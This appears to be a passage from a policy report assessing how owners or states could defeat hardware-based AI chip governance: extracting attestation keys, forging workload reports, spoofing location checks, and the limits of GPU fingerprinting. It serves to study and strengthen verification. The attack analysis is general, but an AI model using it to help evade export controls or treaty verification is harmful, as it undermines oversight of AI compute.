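An accelerator is also very large. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and only a tiny fraction of them handle its keys. For comparison, a licence-checking block in the off-switch design described earlier would have about 40,000, or one two-millionth of the H100's total.

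Lohrke and colleagues conceded that finding the right registers in a dense commercial chip might be hard. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) showed, on a complex twelfth-generation Intel chip, that an analyst can locate particular sub-circuits in an unfamiliar chip of this kind. Reading out a key takes much more than locating the circuit that holds it, but the result suggests that size alone won't hide the key for long. Chips of the same model also share a layout, so an attacker has to search only once per model.

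*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* observes that smaller features, more layers of wiring and advanced packaging make it harder for an attacker to find a security circuit. They also make it harder for a defender to find a Trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture.

### Noise from the rest of the chip

An accelerator draws hundreds of watts and runs at gigahertz speeds, so it produces much more electrical noise than the microcontrollers and FPGAs used in PUF experiments. That noise should make it harder for an attacker measuring power to pick out the signing circuit's faint signal.

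Extra noise shouldn't stop an attack, however. Averaging recordings reduces random noise by the square root of their number, so ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many recordings. The attack on a ring-oscillator PUF described in the previous section used 10,000 recordings. With ten times the noise, a similar attack would need a million, which would take about 12 days at one per second.

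The owner also controls what the rest of the chip does. In a busy data centre, other activity on the chip might drown out the signing circuit's signal, but an owner testing a chip in private can leave most of it idle. A designer can respond by limiting how often the chip signs, which would make the extra recordings slower to collect. There appears to be no published power analysis of an AI accelerator's signing circuit, so it is unclear how much protection the noise gives in practice.

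### Packaging and stacked memory

A modern accelerator is several chips in one package, with the processor beside stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. This helps against attacks like TEE.fail, which record the traffic between a server's processor and its removable memory modules. To do the same to an accelerator, an attacker would first have to open the package and then reach connections that are far smaller and more numerous than those of a memory module.

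That protection comes from the package's construction, not from encryption, and many accelerator designs don't encrypt their memory. Wang and colleagues found that designs without memory encryption can't defend against physical attacks. A verifier who relies on the package therefore assumes that no one can open it and keep the chip working.

The packaging gives the processor itself less protection. Manufacturers mount these processors face down, so the back of the silicon faces the cooler. Optical attacks need access to the back, which is harder to reach on many smaller chips.

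*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on systems running language models, but most if not all of those systems used ordinary single chips. The paper predicts that attacks on systems built from several small chips will be equally realistic, but it doesn't present such an attack.

### Power from the back of the chip

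*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) reports that failure analysts began examining chips from the back as metal layers were added to the front. Chip makers are now moving the wiring that supplies power to the back as well, to improve efficiency and free space on the front. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that this dense metal blocks traditional failure analysis. It should block many optical attacks for the same reason.

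But Hopper and Blackwell, the chips governments would have to deal with first, don't have backside power. Chip makers also still have to find faults in their own products, and the methods they develop to see past the metal will probably reach attackers in time, as the old ones did. Electronics360 treats the metal as a problem for engineers, and nobody seems to have published a test of it as a defence.

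| Condition | Likely effect on an attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Process of 7 nm or below | Hinders optical attacks | Physical argument, no published attempt on a PUF |
| Very large chip | Slows the first search | Researchers have located circuits on a complex Intel chip |
| Electrical noise | Requires more recordings | General statistics, apparently untested on accelerators |
| Memory inside the package | Hinders recording of memory traffic | Design of the package, no published attempt |
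| Back of the chip faces the cooler | Helps optical attacks | Common mounting method |
| Power wiring on the back | Hinders optical attacks | Engineers' experience of debugging, untested as a defence |

### Taking a chip out of service

An attacker who needs a laboratory has to remove the accelerator from its server. This may not attract attention, because chips in large clusters break down, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that developers need physical access to repair them. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and 1% are out for repair at any time. A verifier who noticed 1,000 missing chips would have no reason to suspect the two or three that had gone to a laboratory. The owner could also attack chips that had never been in service.

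Heat is a more serious difficulty. An accelerator at full load needs its cooler pressed against the silicon, and an attacker has to remove the cooler to observe the back of the running chip. The small chips in the PUF experiments didn't have this problem. However, signing a report is a short calculation by a small circuit, and the attacker doesn't need the rest of the chip to do any work. No published work shows whether an accelerator would still sign reports with its cooler removed and the rest of the chip idle, though its manufacturer could test this fairly easily.

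TEE.fail avoids most of these difficulties. The server keeps running with its processor and cooler in place, and Schneier quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes. An owner could do it in the data centre, perhaps during ordinary maintenance.

A company that wanted to tamper with its chips would have to involve technicians, and probably an outside laboratory if it meant to open them. Any of these people could report it. If the company rents space in someone else's data centre, the staff there might also notice. Laboratory studies don't measure this risk of exposure, but it may deter an ordinary company more than the chip's packaging does. A government laboratory has more control over what its employees disclose.

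Inspections raise the attacker's risk further. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. That would work for attacks that open the package, provided the inspectors see every chip, including the broken ones. But in the TEE.fail attack, the recording device sits outside the processor, and the attacker can remove it afterwards. An inspector who looked only at the processor would find it intact, so seals would have to cover the server's memory too.

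An owner who wants to forge attestations can use an attack that destroys the chip, such as the electron microscope attack on the oxide-breakdown PUF. An owner who wants to get around an operating licence needs to keep using the chip, so they would have to alter the licence check and then return the accelerator to full service, with its memory, cooling and power all working. Packaging and heat therefore protect licences better than they protect attestation keys.

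### Who the adversary is

Which of these obstacles matter depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, which differ in how much an attacker will spend and how much it fears discovery. Ansari instead sorts attackers by what they can do.

| Ansari's tier | Attacks that Ansari considers realistic | Usual CNAS context | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
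| Commercial actors | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Minimally adversarial | TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack on servers |
| Well-resourced non-state groups | Selected physical attacks, such as power analysis and induced faults | Covertly adversarial | Side-channel attacks on PUFs in FPGAs |
| Nation-states | Microprobing, circuit editing, full reverse engineering, backdoors in the supply chain | Openly adversarial, or covertly adversarial under a treaty | Attacks on opened chips, down to 20 nm |

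Ansari describes the attacks open to commercial actors as mostly logical rather than physical, and thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with them. TEE.fail makes this look too optimistic for servers, because an attack that costs under $1,000 is within reach of almost any company. The risk of discovery holds commercial owners back, as CNAS's definition implies, rather than a lack of money or skill.

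For well-resourced attackers, Ansari is more worried about small security circuits. The off-switch design relies on blocks of about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for defences against power analysis and induced faults. In smart cards and payment terminals, such defences take extra space, power and design effort. Ansari is discussing licence checks, not PUFs, but a compact signing circuit would need the same defences.

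At the top tier, Ansari accepts that states with specialised laboratories can open and edit chips, but considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. An attacker who wants only a signing key may not need to attack that many, as the next section discusses. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because it reaches every chip in a production run.

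A PUF would be little help against such a backdoor, because a malicious circuit could copy the key whenever the chip regenerated it from the unpredictable variations in the PUF's cells. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* raises a related problem for systems that put the root of trust in a separate small chip, which an untrusted manufacturer could compromise.

The two ways of sorting attackers don't match neatly, because wealth and openness are separate things. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers adversaries that range from a covert, billion-dollar project by a non-state group, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips, to a nation-state acting in the open. A state can also have every reason to hide. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even in the worst case, members of an AI agreement would want any cheating to stay secret. It borrows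 a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, by which cheating is deterred when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a forged report were worth $100 million to a state and inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering the forgery, deterring the state would require a loss of more than $1 billion if it were caught. A treaty could plausibly impose that loss through sanctions or a rival's decision to resume its own programme.

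The weak point is the probability of detection. A report signed with a stolen key passes every check that a genuine one does, so attestation adds almost nothing to that probability. Detection has to come from inspections, informants or inconsistencies, such as a data centre using more electricity than its reported activity would need. The rule also assumes the cheater cares about the consequences, and a state that has decided to leave the agreement may not.

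## What would an extracted key allow, and would it scale?

What an owner gains from a stolen key depends on what the verifier uses it for and how many chips one key can cover.

### Location checks

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key and defeat a ping-based location check. Supporters of these checks tend to assume the key can't be extracted. For example, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the chip's private key as "unextractable". That paper is by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location technology.

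A stolen key lets another computer answer attestation requests as the chip it came from, but not as any other chip. If the verifier keeps a list of every chip and its public key, an owner who wants to divert 1,000 chips has to extract the key from each one. An attack that destroys the chip, like the electron microscope attack on the oxide-breakdown PUF, is useless to a smuggler, who has no reason to hide the location of a chip that no longer works.

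### Workload reports

One extracted key is enough to forge some workload reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives examples of what a developer might want to prove: that a safety evaluation produced a certain result, that training avoided a prohibited dataset, or that total computation stayed below a limit. The safety result might rest on a single signed report, and the key used to forge it could even come from a chip that the attacker had destroyed, as long as nobody checked that the chip still existed.

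Hiding computation takes more keys if each GPU reports its own work than if a server's main processor reports for all its GPUs. Suppose an owner trains a model on 10,000 GPUs and wants to conceal a tenth of the work. If each GPU signs its own count, the owner needs about 1,000 keys to make 1,000 busy GPUs look idle. If the main processor does the counting for a server with eight GPUs, the owner needs only 125 processor keys, and TEE.fail has shown that an owner can extract such a key cheaply.

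Key extraction can also harm honest owners. Once a verifier learns that people can extract keys from a chip model, it can't tell that model's true reports from forged ones, so it can't rely on any of them.

### Licences

An extracted device key doesn't help the owner forge a licence that the chip checks with a public key. The owner therefore has to disable the licence check separately on every chip, unless the licence depends on a location check.

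*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that an earlier version, which relied on the security hardware already in chips, could be vulnerable to physical attacks on single points of failure. The newer design therefore spreads the check over many small blocks, each controlling some logic that the chip needs. Ansari considers a version with 10,000 blocks per chip, where the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. If disabling one block cost an attacker $1, unlocking a chip would cost $10,000.

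The secret that matters most for licences is the regulator's own signing key, because a thief who had it could unlock every chip.

### Secrets that cover many chips

NVIDIA fuses a separate signing key into each GPU, so stealing one key exposes only that chip. Other secrets are shared across a whole product line. For example, if a chip with Caliptra unscrambles its fused secret with a key wired into the circuit, every chip made from that design has the same wired-in key. An attacker has to find that key only once, but would still need to read each chip's fuses. A PUF has the advantage that its key differs from chip to chip, so the attacker has to start again each time.

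A key unique to one device can still do widespread damage if the verifier doesn't check which device signed. Some verifiers check only that the report came from a genuine, up-to-date Intel processor. One key extracted with TEE.fail would let an owner sign false reports for any number of machines until somebody revoked the key. A verifier can prevent this by recording which key belongs to which machine.

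| Leaked secret | What a thief could do | How to limit the damage | What the verifier has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's device key | Answer or report falsely as that chip | Revoke one certificate | That the chip isn't where it should be, or isn't doing what the report states |
| One processor's key, where any genuine processor will do | Sign reports for any number of machines | Revoke the certificate and tie each key to a machine | The same key signing for different machines |
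| Key wired into every chip of a model | Unscramble the fused secret of any chip whose fuses the thief can read | Redesign or replace the chips | That someone has extracted it from any chip of the model |
| Manufacturer's certificate key | Create identities for chips that don't exist | Replace the certificates that depend on it | Certificates that match no chip in the production records |
| Regulator's licence key | Unlock every chip | Change the public key in every chip, if possible | Licences that the regulator never issued |

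The last remedy may not be available. According to Ansari, the off-switch design wires the public key permanently into the chip. This stops an owner from replacing it, but also stops the regulator from doing so after a leak. A chip could instead require signatures from several governments, so that stealing one government's key wouldn't be enough.

### Noticing that a key has leaked

When a manufacturer revokes a chip's certificate, verifiers stop accepting that chip's signatures. IAPS compares this to how mobile networks block stolen phones. Every phone has an identification number, and a network refuses to register a phone whose number is on a blocklist.

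Unlike someone whose phone is stolen, an owner who has extracted a chip's key won't report it, so the verifier has to discover the extraction from other evidence. IAPS lists several warning signs, such as a chip that stops responding, a chip that responds from an impossible location like the middle of the ocean, and a sudden change in a chip's response time. An innocent change to a data centre's network can also alter the response time, so these signs justify an investigation rather than immediate revocation.

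A careful owner would avoid most of these clues. If the owner put the stolen key on a server in the same building as the original chip, the reply time would hardly change. The verifier might still see two replies signed with the same key if the smuggled chip went online, but the owner could keep it offline. The best remaining clue might be the smuggled chip turning up in a police raid or a second-hand sale, with a serial number that the registry lists in another country. Ansari lists registry inconsistencies as one way to catch a state that attacks its own chips.

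This works only if the registry is accurate, and chips often change hands. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study discussed below, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales.

A smuggled chip also keeps running after its certificate is revoked, unless it needs a fresh licence. A regulator needs some penalty for owners whose chips fail the check or never respond to it. NVIDIA has not announced what will happen to cloud companies that decline to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

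If a working extraction method becomes public, the verifier won't know who has used it, so revoking individual certificates is no longer enough. The verifier would have to distrust every chip of that model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that AI chips with insecure built-in features may need replacing.

### What 1,000 keys would cost

Ansari gives no figures for the claim that probing thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for states, but a simple formula can test it. If an attacker wants N keys, the expected cost of each is

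F ÷ N + (w + p × c) ÷ (1 − p),

where F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, w is the cost of working on one chip, p is the fraction of chips that the attack destroys without yielding a usable key, and c is the price of a chip.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed cost is $5 million, the work costs $20,000 per chip, the attacker loses half the chips, and each chip is worth $30,000. Each key then takes two chips on average, which adds $40,000 in work and $30,000 for the lost chip. A single key costs about $5.07 million. If the attacker extracts 1,000 keys, the fixed cost is spread to $5,000 per key, and the total falls to $75,000 per key.

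| Number of keys | $20,000 of work, half the chips lost | $1,000 of work, half the chips lost | $1,000 of work, a tenth of the chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,070,000 | $5,032,000 | $5,004,000 |
| 100 | $120,000 | $82,000 | $54,000 |
| 1,000 | $75,000 | $37,000 | $9,400 |
| 10,000 | $70,500 | $32,500 | $4,900 |

Only the price of a chip is reasonably well known. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* puts 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia. That is at most $37,500 each.

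There appear to be no published figures for the other three inputs on an AI accelerator. The $1,000 in the table is an informal estimate by Jonathan_H on LessWrong (*All of Jonathan_H's Comments + Replies*), who wrote that modifying a chip with rented equipment probably costs less than that. Nobody has shown that extracting an accelerator's key would be as cheap as altering its circuits.

The fixed cost determines whether stealing one key is worthwhile, but it hardly matters to a large smuggler. Spread over the 8,000 chips in the Russian deal, $5 million is $625 per chip. At that scale, whether stealing keys is worthwhile depends on the cost of the work on each chip and the fraction of chips lost.

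Whether key theft would scale also depends on what a key is worth. A smuggler who could sell a $30,000 chip legally gains only the premium that a buyer in a restricted country will pay. If that premium were 50%, or $15,000, stealing keys would lose money at $75,000 or $37,000 each but be profitable at $9,400. A government with no other way to get the chips may value them at far more than their market price, and could accept any of these costs.

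There is plenty of demand. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $13.5 billion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced some of the routes, including one through the owners of an importer that has handled $4.6 billion of chips.

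Labour would be a problem at that scale. In the antifuse attack on a 40 nm microcontroller, preparing one target took a day. At a day per chip and 250 working days a year, 8,000 chips would take 32 person-years and 450,000 would take 1,800 person-years. An accelerator would probably take longer to prepare than a microcontroller. A state could manage the smaller job but would have trouble keeping it secret.

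Ansari's argument therefore seems right for smugglers if the work on each chip is expensive or often destroys it. It is less convincing for a state that needs only a few thousand chips. TEE.fail avoids the scaling problem because its cheap equipment can be reused. At the three minutes per server that Schneier quotes, an owner could get through 1,000 servers in about 50 hours, plus analysis time, so the difficulty of scaling gives little protection to a verifier that relies on those processors' keys.

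### Compromise before the chip is sold

The cost per chip would be very different for a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. If planting one cost $50 million (again, an illustrative figure) and the production run contained a million chips, the cost would be $50 per chip. The attacker wouldn't have to open any packages, and the verifier would see nothing wrong in the registry because every chip would have a genuine key and be where it should be.

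But planting a backdoor requires access that most attackers lack. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the most advanced processors, so a smuggler or an importing country would have to infiltrate one of those companies, a chip designer or a packaging firm. Finding the backdoor in one chip would also discredit every chip in the production run.

The threat is greater under a treaty, because the country that hosts the manufacturer may be one of the parties. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" for verification built into chips. They propose combining it with five other, largely independent sources of evidence: devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state that forged a chip's report would then also have to falsify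 the power readings and prevent staff from revealing the violation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably still get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress, while the measures that rely on people need less preparation.

### Using location checks to find leads

Location checks could help export control officials even if some smugglers beat them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. The checks could serve that goal by flagging suspicious chips and making smugglers spend money on evasion.

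In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged five kinds of tracking method, including video inspections and GPS, by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Even so, the researchers write that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

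Two of these shortcomings have nothing to do with stolen keys. Voltgrid News reports CSET's estimate that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Pings also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia can use them from China while the chips pass every location check without spoofing.

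IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore distinguishes checking where a chip is from checking who has it and what they use it for. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, similarly points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer also argues that smugglers could easily reroute or disable the pings. That is less persuasive, because rerouting only makes a chip look farther away, and a silent chip is itself suspicious. Hoefer's worry that the burden would fall mainly on law-abiding companies is more reasonable, since their chips will sometimes go silent too.

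The verifier's costs look manageable. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An earlier IAPS estimate was less than $1 million for several years. Both figures are small compared with a single $300 million smuggling deal.

CSET recommends a central ping-based system, run by a trusted third party, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. This should work well against smugglers who can't forge a chip's replies. But an owner who extracts the keys and keeps them on a server where the chips are supposed to be may produce no leads, so inspectors who only follow up leads would never visit.

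Random inspections would fill that gap, and they work best against cheating on a large scale. Suppose an owner is supposed to have 10,000 chips in a data centre but has moved 1,000 abroad and is answering their attestation challenges with stolen keys. An inspector who picks 20 chips at random and asks to see each one has an 88% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the owner has moved only 10 chips, the chance falls to about 2%. The inspector would also need to confirm that each chip was the real one, for example by connecting to it directly and having it sign a challenge and run a demanding calculation.

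## Could a hardware fingerprint replace a stored key?

Tee and Happel proposed in May 2026 that the verifier identify each GPU by measuring manufacturing differences in its silicon, so that there is no key to extract. Their aim was to stop an owner from answering location checks with a stolen key and a decoy.

### From a fixed fingerprint to a fresh one

Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen had already found PUF behaviour in a graphics card, NVIDIA's GTX 295, in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015). The card's shared memory starts up in a chip-specific pattern, and a simple program could copy almost all of that memory. Repeated readings of one device differed in about 5% of their bits, while readings from 17 different devices differed from one another in 40% to 60%. These figures are close to those for SRAM PUFs in microcontrollers. The researchers could not reach any such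 pattern on the AMD processor they tested, because it cleared its registers and cache first.

After a driver update, much of the memory that had held the fingerprint was blank, and the same program found no fingerprint on a newer NVIDIA card. Van Aubel and colleagues also warned that anyone with administrator access could read the pattern and impersonate the machine. The machine's owner always has that access, so a fixed fingerprint that software can read protects less than a fused key.

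Tee and Happel avoid this by making the fingerprint depend on a seed, a number the verifier chooses. Before a chip is sold, its maker runs a fingerprinting program on it with many random seeds and records the results. Later, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds. The chip runs the program and returns the result, and the server checks that it resembles the recorded one and arrived in time. The server uses each seed only once, so the owner gains nothing by saving old replies. The set of possible seeds must also be too large for the owner to run in advance. Even a 32-bit seed has 4.3 billion possible values, and at 2.9 seconds each, one GPU would need nearly 400 years to run them all.

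This makes the whole GPU behave like a strong PUF. The seeds are the challenges, the fingerprints are the responses, and the server's records work like the bank's secret list in the bank-card example.

The server can only use seeds that the maker recorded in the list before the sale. If the maker ran each seed eight times, as in the experiment below, registration would take about 23 seconds per seed. One check a day for five years needs about 1,800 seeds, or about 12 hours per chip, and hourly checks would need 12 days. As with other strong PUFs, the verifier also has to keep the list secret, but the owner does not have the list, whereas a fused key is inside the chip the owner holds.

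### A race inside the GPU

A GPU contains many processors that work in parallel, 132 of them in NVIDIA's H200. In Tee and Happel's program, one thread on each processor reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number a thread reads depends on when it reaches the counter. With three processors, one chip might return 0, 2, 1 and another 1, 0, 2. The distance between these two fingerprints is the sum of the differences at each position, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

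The seed determines which thread takes part on each processor and how long it waits before starting. Both change from round to round, and the program joins the results of many rounds into one long fingerprint. This resembles the race in an arbiter PUF, an approach *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already adapted to recognise website visitors' GPUs.

Races between threads also produce noise. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) used them to generate random numbers on NVIDIA's A100 because their outcome was so unpredictable. As with SRAM, part of the result is stable and part is random, so Tee and Happel had to find a version of the race in which the stable part dominates. They did this by trial and error, since NVIDIA does not publish enough detail about how its chips work for them to design one from first principles.

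### The test on 24 GPUs

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs to register a fingerprint and the other two as later checks, and matched each check to the GPU with the closest registered fingerprint. They combined the results over the possible ways of splitting the runs.

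A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). The errors arose because a GPU's fingerprint occasionally differed a lot from its earlier ones. Using the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

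The widths of these intervals match a calculation that treats every run, or pair of runs, as independent. They therefore describe how reliably the method recognises these 24 chips, but are weak evidence of how often two chips among thousands would look alike. The 24 chips form 276 pairs, whereas 10,000 chips would form about 50 million.

If a verifier checked 10,000 honest chips once a day and 1.2% failed, it would have 120 false alarms a day. The experiment found no errors with paired runs, but the interval includes error rates up to 1.5%, or 150 false alarms a day. The verifier would need a way to repeat failed checks before accusing anyone.

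Tee and Happel say the method needs testing on more GPUs and seeds, and that larger numbers would probably require more runs per chip. They also don't know whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use. They suggest registering each chip under a range of conditions, or modelling how its fingerprint drifts. No one has yet moved a chip to another server and measured it again, so part of the fingerprint could come from the server, for instance from its cooling. The GTX 295 result is a reason to test driver updates too.

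### How steady the timing has to be

The server measures the signal's travel time plus the time the GPU spends on the program. Any uncertainty about the second becomes uncertainty about distance. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, a proposal for checking chip locations over mobile networks, estimate the distance an owner can hide as

d = v × (T − T_min) ÷ 2,

where v is the speed of a signal in fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, T is the slowest reply the server accepts, and T_min is the fastest reply an honest chip gives. Each millisecond between T and T_min is therefore worth 100 kilometres. The server can't simply set T very low, because it would then reject honest chips.

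If the program's running time varies by 1%, the gap is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 2,900 kilometres. Singapore, which IAPS lists among the places with a high risk of chip diversion, is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen. An owner could register a GPU in Singapore, run it in Shenzhen, and relay the server's messages between the two without exceeding the time limit.

A stored key avoids this problem because it is quick to use. In the design that Rajaraman and colleagues describe, the chip takes about 10 microseconds to encrypt and authenticate its reply, which corresponds to one kilometre of distance.

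The table shows how much total variation a check could tolerate.

| Distance an owner could hide | Allowed variation | As a share of a 2.9-second run | As a share of a 0.1-second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 km | 29 ms | 1% | 29% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.34% | 10% |
| 300 km | 3 ms | 0.10% | 3% |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.034% | 1% |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects location checks to be precise only to country level. A margin of 1,000 kilometres might therefore be acceptable far from any restricted country, which means keeping timing variation below about 0.3%. Near a border such as Kaliningrad's, the limit would be closer to 0.03%. Network delays also count towards this limit. Tee and Happel recognise that inconsistent timing would help an owner hide a move, but they don't report how much their running time varied.

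GPU programs can have fairly steady running times. Ivanov and colleagues wrote one for the A100 that computes a checksum of its own code, so a correct answer within the time limit shows that nobody altered the program. Over 100 runs it took 0.494 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds, or about 0.2%. This variation was small enough to detect a single extra instruction in the main loop. If a 2.9-second run varied by the same proportion, a time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average would leave about 1,300 kilometres of room.

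But their conditions were much easier. The verifier ran on the same machine as the GPU and knew its clock speed, and the attacker controlled only software. In a location check, the owner controls the clock, cooling and power. Tee and Happel point out that an owner might overclock the GPU or find a faster way to run the program. Saving 1% of the time would hide a move of 2,900 kilometres, and saving 7% would hide a move to the other side of the world. Ivanov and colleagues guarded against speedups by making their program use about 99% of the GPU's peak capacity, which leaves little room for improvement. Nobody has shown that the fingerprinting program is close to that limit.

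Random variation is easier to deal with than a deliberate speed-up that exactly cancels a relay's delay, because averaging reduces only the random variation. Averaging 100 runs would reduce it tenfold, while the delay from a long relay would stay roughly the same. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, a single check rejected only 27% of replies relayed over 150 kilometres, but a rule that counted late replies over 1,000 checks flagged every chip relayed over 100 kilometres.

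A shorter program would help more. If it ran for a tenth of a second, a 1% variation in running time would correspond to only 100 kilometres. But the program repeats the race many times to separate the chip's characteristic behaviour from noise, and we don't know how much accuracy it would lose with fewer rounds.

### Measuring identity and location separately

A verifier could also time the network without the slow fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay (2026) did this in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* to let customers who rent a GPU check that they got what they paid for. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processors takes to reach different parts of memory. On one RTX 5090, a consumer card, they repeated the measurement 358 times over six hours at full load, and the typical variation was 0.025% of the average delay.

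That is impressive stability, but for one chip on one afternoon at a fairly constant temperature. The evidence on telling chips apart is weaker. Alpay and Alpay tested five GPUs, all of different models. Their program always distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but those are different products with different numbers of processors. Catching a decoy requires telling apart two GPUs of the same model, and for that they rely on earlier research. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic that reveal its model but are the same for every GPU of that model.

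Alpay and Alpay checked the location of a server with a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, by timing connections to it from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. After discarding one physically impossible reading, they placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An earlier measurement of a machine said to be in Sofia used fewer devices and could not rule out Reykjavik.

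But these timings located the server's network connection, not the GPU. An owner could leave an ordinary server at the approved site and forward the fingerprint request to a GPU in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this, because a proxy can't reproduce the registered chip's measurements. That stops a proxy from answering with a different GPU, but a proxy that forwards the real GPU's answer would succeed unless the verifier timed the fingerprint response. Their measurements also don't depend on a fresh seed, so an owner could save them and resend them.

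### Predicting the answers

Tee and Happel's method is secure only if nobody can produce a chip's answer in time without the chip. They require this to hold even if the adversary has the program and other GPUs' answers to the same seed. They call this requirement difficult and think meeting it would take several rounds of attempted attacks and redesign, preferably with help from someone who knows the chip's inner workings. No attacks on the method appear to have been published, but it is only months old.

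Strong PUFs have a discouraging record. The outcome of a race on an H200 might depend on a modest number of fixed delays, as in an arbiter PUF, or the memory system might make it much harder to predict. An owner trying to predict the outcomes could collect plenty of data, since a single GPU can complete about 30,000 runs a day. The predictions would only have to be accurate to within the noise that the verifier tolerates, as with the commercial radio tag that Becker cloned in 2015.

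A successful prediction method could be worse for a regulator than key extraction, because it might need only software and time on each GPU. An owner could then use it on every GPU in a data centre without opening any chip packages.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who had defeated all the known ones would still fear an unseen one. But the server can check a chip's answer only if someone has already run that program on the chip. The maker would have to run the extra programs before the sale and keep them secret for years, or inspectors would have to register the chips again later.

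### Where a fingerprint would help

On present evidence, replacing the key altogether would be a bad idea. A stored key is known to be vulnerable in principle, but a fingerprint would rely on an assumption that nobody has tested, and it would make the location check much less precise. Workload reports would also still need a key, because a fingerprint can show which chip answered but can't sign a statement about what the chip computed.

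Using a fingerprint alongside a stored key makes more sense than replacing the key. A smuggler with a stolen key can keep the real chip offline. If the server also asks for fingerprints, the smuggler has to either keep the chip connected to answer on demand or predict its answers. This would be a real obstacle even with loose timing. One fingerprint run an hour would take less than 0.1% of the GPU's time, although the GPU would probably have to pause its other work. Monfared and colleagues found that their timed tests ran slower when language models were running on the same GPU.

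Fingerprints look most promising for inspections, where an inspector has the GPU at hand and the distance calculation doesn't matter. IAPS describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. IAPS suggests that officials could make such schemes harder by demanding that an owner send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours.

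The officials would then have to confirm they had received the right chips, without relying on serial numbers or on keys that the owner might have stolen. If the maker had registered each chip's fingerprint, officials could run the same program on a computer they controlled, where the owner could not relay the question or substitute a prediction. The fingerprint would still have to survive shipping and a change of server, which researchers could test by measuring a few hundred GPUs before and after a journey.

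## What tamper resistance would governance hardware need?

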